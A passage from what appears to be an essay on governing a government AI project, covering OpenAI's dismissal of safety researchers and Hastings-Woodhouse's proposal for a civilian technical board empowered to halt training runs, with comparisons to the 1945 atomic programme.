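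In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers said the company was punishing them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to talk. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the company wrote the rules, judged the case and holds the evidence. In a classified project, researchers in the same dispute could face prosecution as well as dismissal.

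Divided authority is the only one of these safeguards aimed directly at preventing a seizure of power, and it is the hardest to design. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers. The Interim Committee of 1945 could only advise, and its four physicists were not full members. She models the new board on the one that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants, where the president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them and no more than three may belong to one party. But she limits the board to technical safety, and her paper mostly leaves out the concentration of power. Such a board could find a model safe while the president used it against his opponents. It would offer little protection if the president could dismiss its members. Congress and the courts would need their own experts and their own access to the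 models, so that no single office had the only capable AI in the government.

The best feature of her design is that stopping is easier than continuing. Any technician could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, but would have to justify the halt within about an hour. The president could order a halt alone. Restarting after a long pause would require more than a simple majority of the board. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this, but a false alarm would delay the project by only hours, and missing a real problem could do far more harm. In August 1945, atomic bombing was set to continue by default until Truman changed the rule after the second bomb.
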